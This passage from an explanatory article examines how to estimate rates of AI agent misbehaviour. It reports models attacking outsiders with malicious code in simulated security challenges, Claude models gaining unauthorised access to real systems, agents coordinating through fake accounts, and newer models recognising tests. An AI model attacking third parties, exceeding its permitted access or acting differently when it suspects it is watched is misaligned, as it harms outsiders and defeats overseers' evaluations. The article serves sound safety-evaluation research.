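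The models' reasoning offers a partial explanation. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training process. Even when a model answers a question about a situation correctly, developers may not be able to rely on that answer to predict what the model will do there.

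### Large changes between releases

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the AISI team placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges where they could attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason for stopping found in the model's reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
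|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate rose with each OpenAI release, while among the Claude models it rose sharply and then fell to almost zero. A forecast of Mythos 5.1's rate based on Mythos 5's would have been wrong by a factor of 200. Two models with the same rate may also need different forecasts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might attack if an attack seemed more practical.

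Some of the rates are less certain than others. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones.

It is hard to establish why the rates fell among the Claude models, because the newer ones also recognise tests more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, and its successors did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Only better training would be a good reason to expect the lower rates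 in ordinary use.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's configuration affects its behaviour among unfamiliar agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. They ran 13 agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default settings. The other 12 were split into three groups of four. The agents in one group differed in their written personality, those in another in their underlying model, and those in the third in their operating rules. These rules set whether an agent had to check each action before taking it and whether it kept its memory between sessions.

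The table gives the lowest and highest value in each group, along with the default agent's result.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9–261 | 0–23 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–3 | 14–20 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules | 66–93 | 5–19 | 5–7 | 4–11 |
| Default agent | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

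Personality made the most difference, mainly to length and style. Someone who read the personality files could have guessed which agent would write the shortest posts, because it had instructions to speak rarely, and which would disagree most, because it had an argumentative personality. However, the size of the effect depends on the chosen personalities, and four milder ones would have produced smaller differences between the agents.

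The operating rules had the widest effect on how many communities an agent joined, but this result is hard to interpret. One agent, which had no memory and had to check its actions, joined 11. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory it formed no attachment to particular communities. But the other agent without memory joined only five, fewer than the default agent.

Each configuration had only one agent, so chance could explain such differences. An early reply might have drawn an agent into one community for the whole week, and its 400 sessions would all reflect that event. The instruction that started each session also differed between groups, so its wording may account for some of the contrast between, for example, the default agent and those running on other models. Running several agents with identical settings would have shown how much behaviour varied by chance.

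### Turning incidents into rates

An incident proves that a behaviour is possible under certain conditions. Estimating its rate also requires counting the occasions when it could have happened and did not, and the estimate depends heavily on which occasions are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which gives one incident per 120 million transcripts. But all four occurred in security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet, and most of the transcripts came from other kinds of work. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 security-test transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible and found three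 incidents, or one in 47,000. Mythos 5's rate in the AISI test was about one in five.

These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in general. AISI had removed safeguards that protect public products, and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The number of known incidents may also be too low, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

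The usual formulas for uncertainty also require that runs don't affect one another, but Mythos 5's runs did. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. If the 43 runs had been independent, nine incidents would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% for the incident rate under AISI's conditions. Because they weren't, the true uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests.

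Statisticians correct for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group. In the earlier example of teams of 16, ρ is about 0.77. A test of 1,600 agents in 100 such teams would give about as precise an estimate of the average rate as a test of 127 independent agents.

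Field studies have a known number of agents and more realistic surroundings, but they are usually too small to detect rare behaviour. If none of 13 independent agents had turned hostile during a week on Moltbook, as many as 21% of similar agents could still do so. OpenAI's replays of past conversations cover far more cases, but they contain only the responses that people and other agents gave to the old model.
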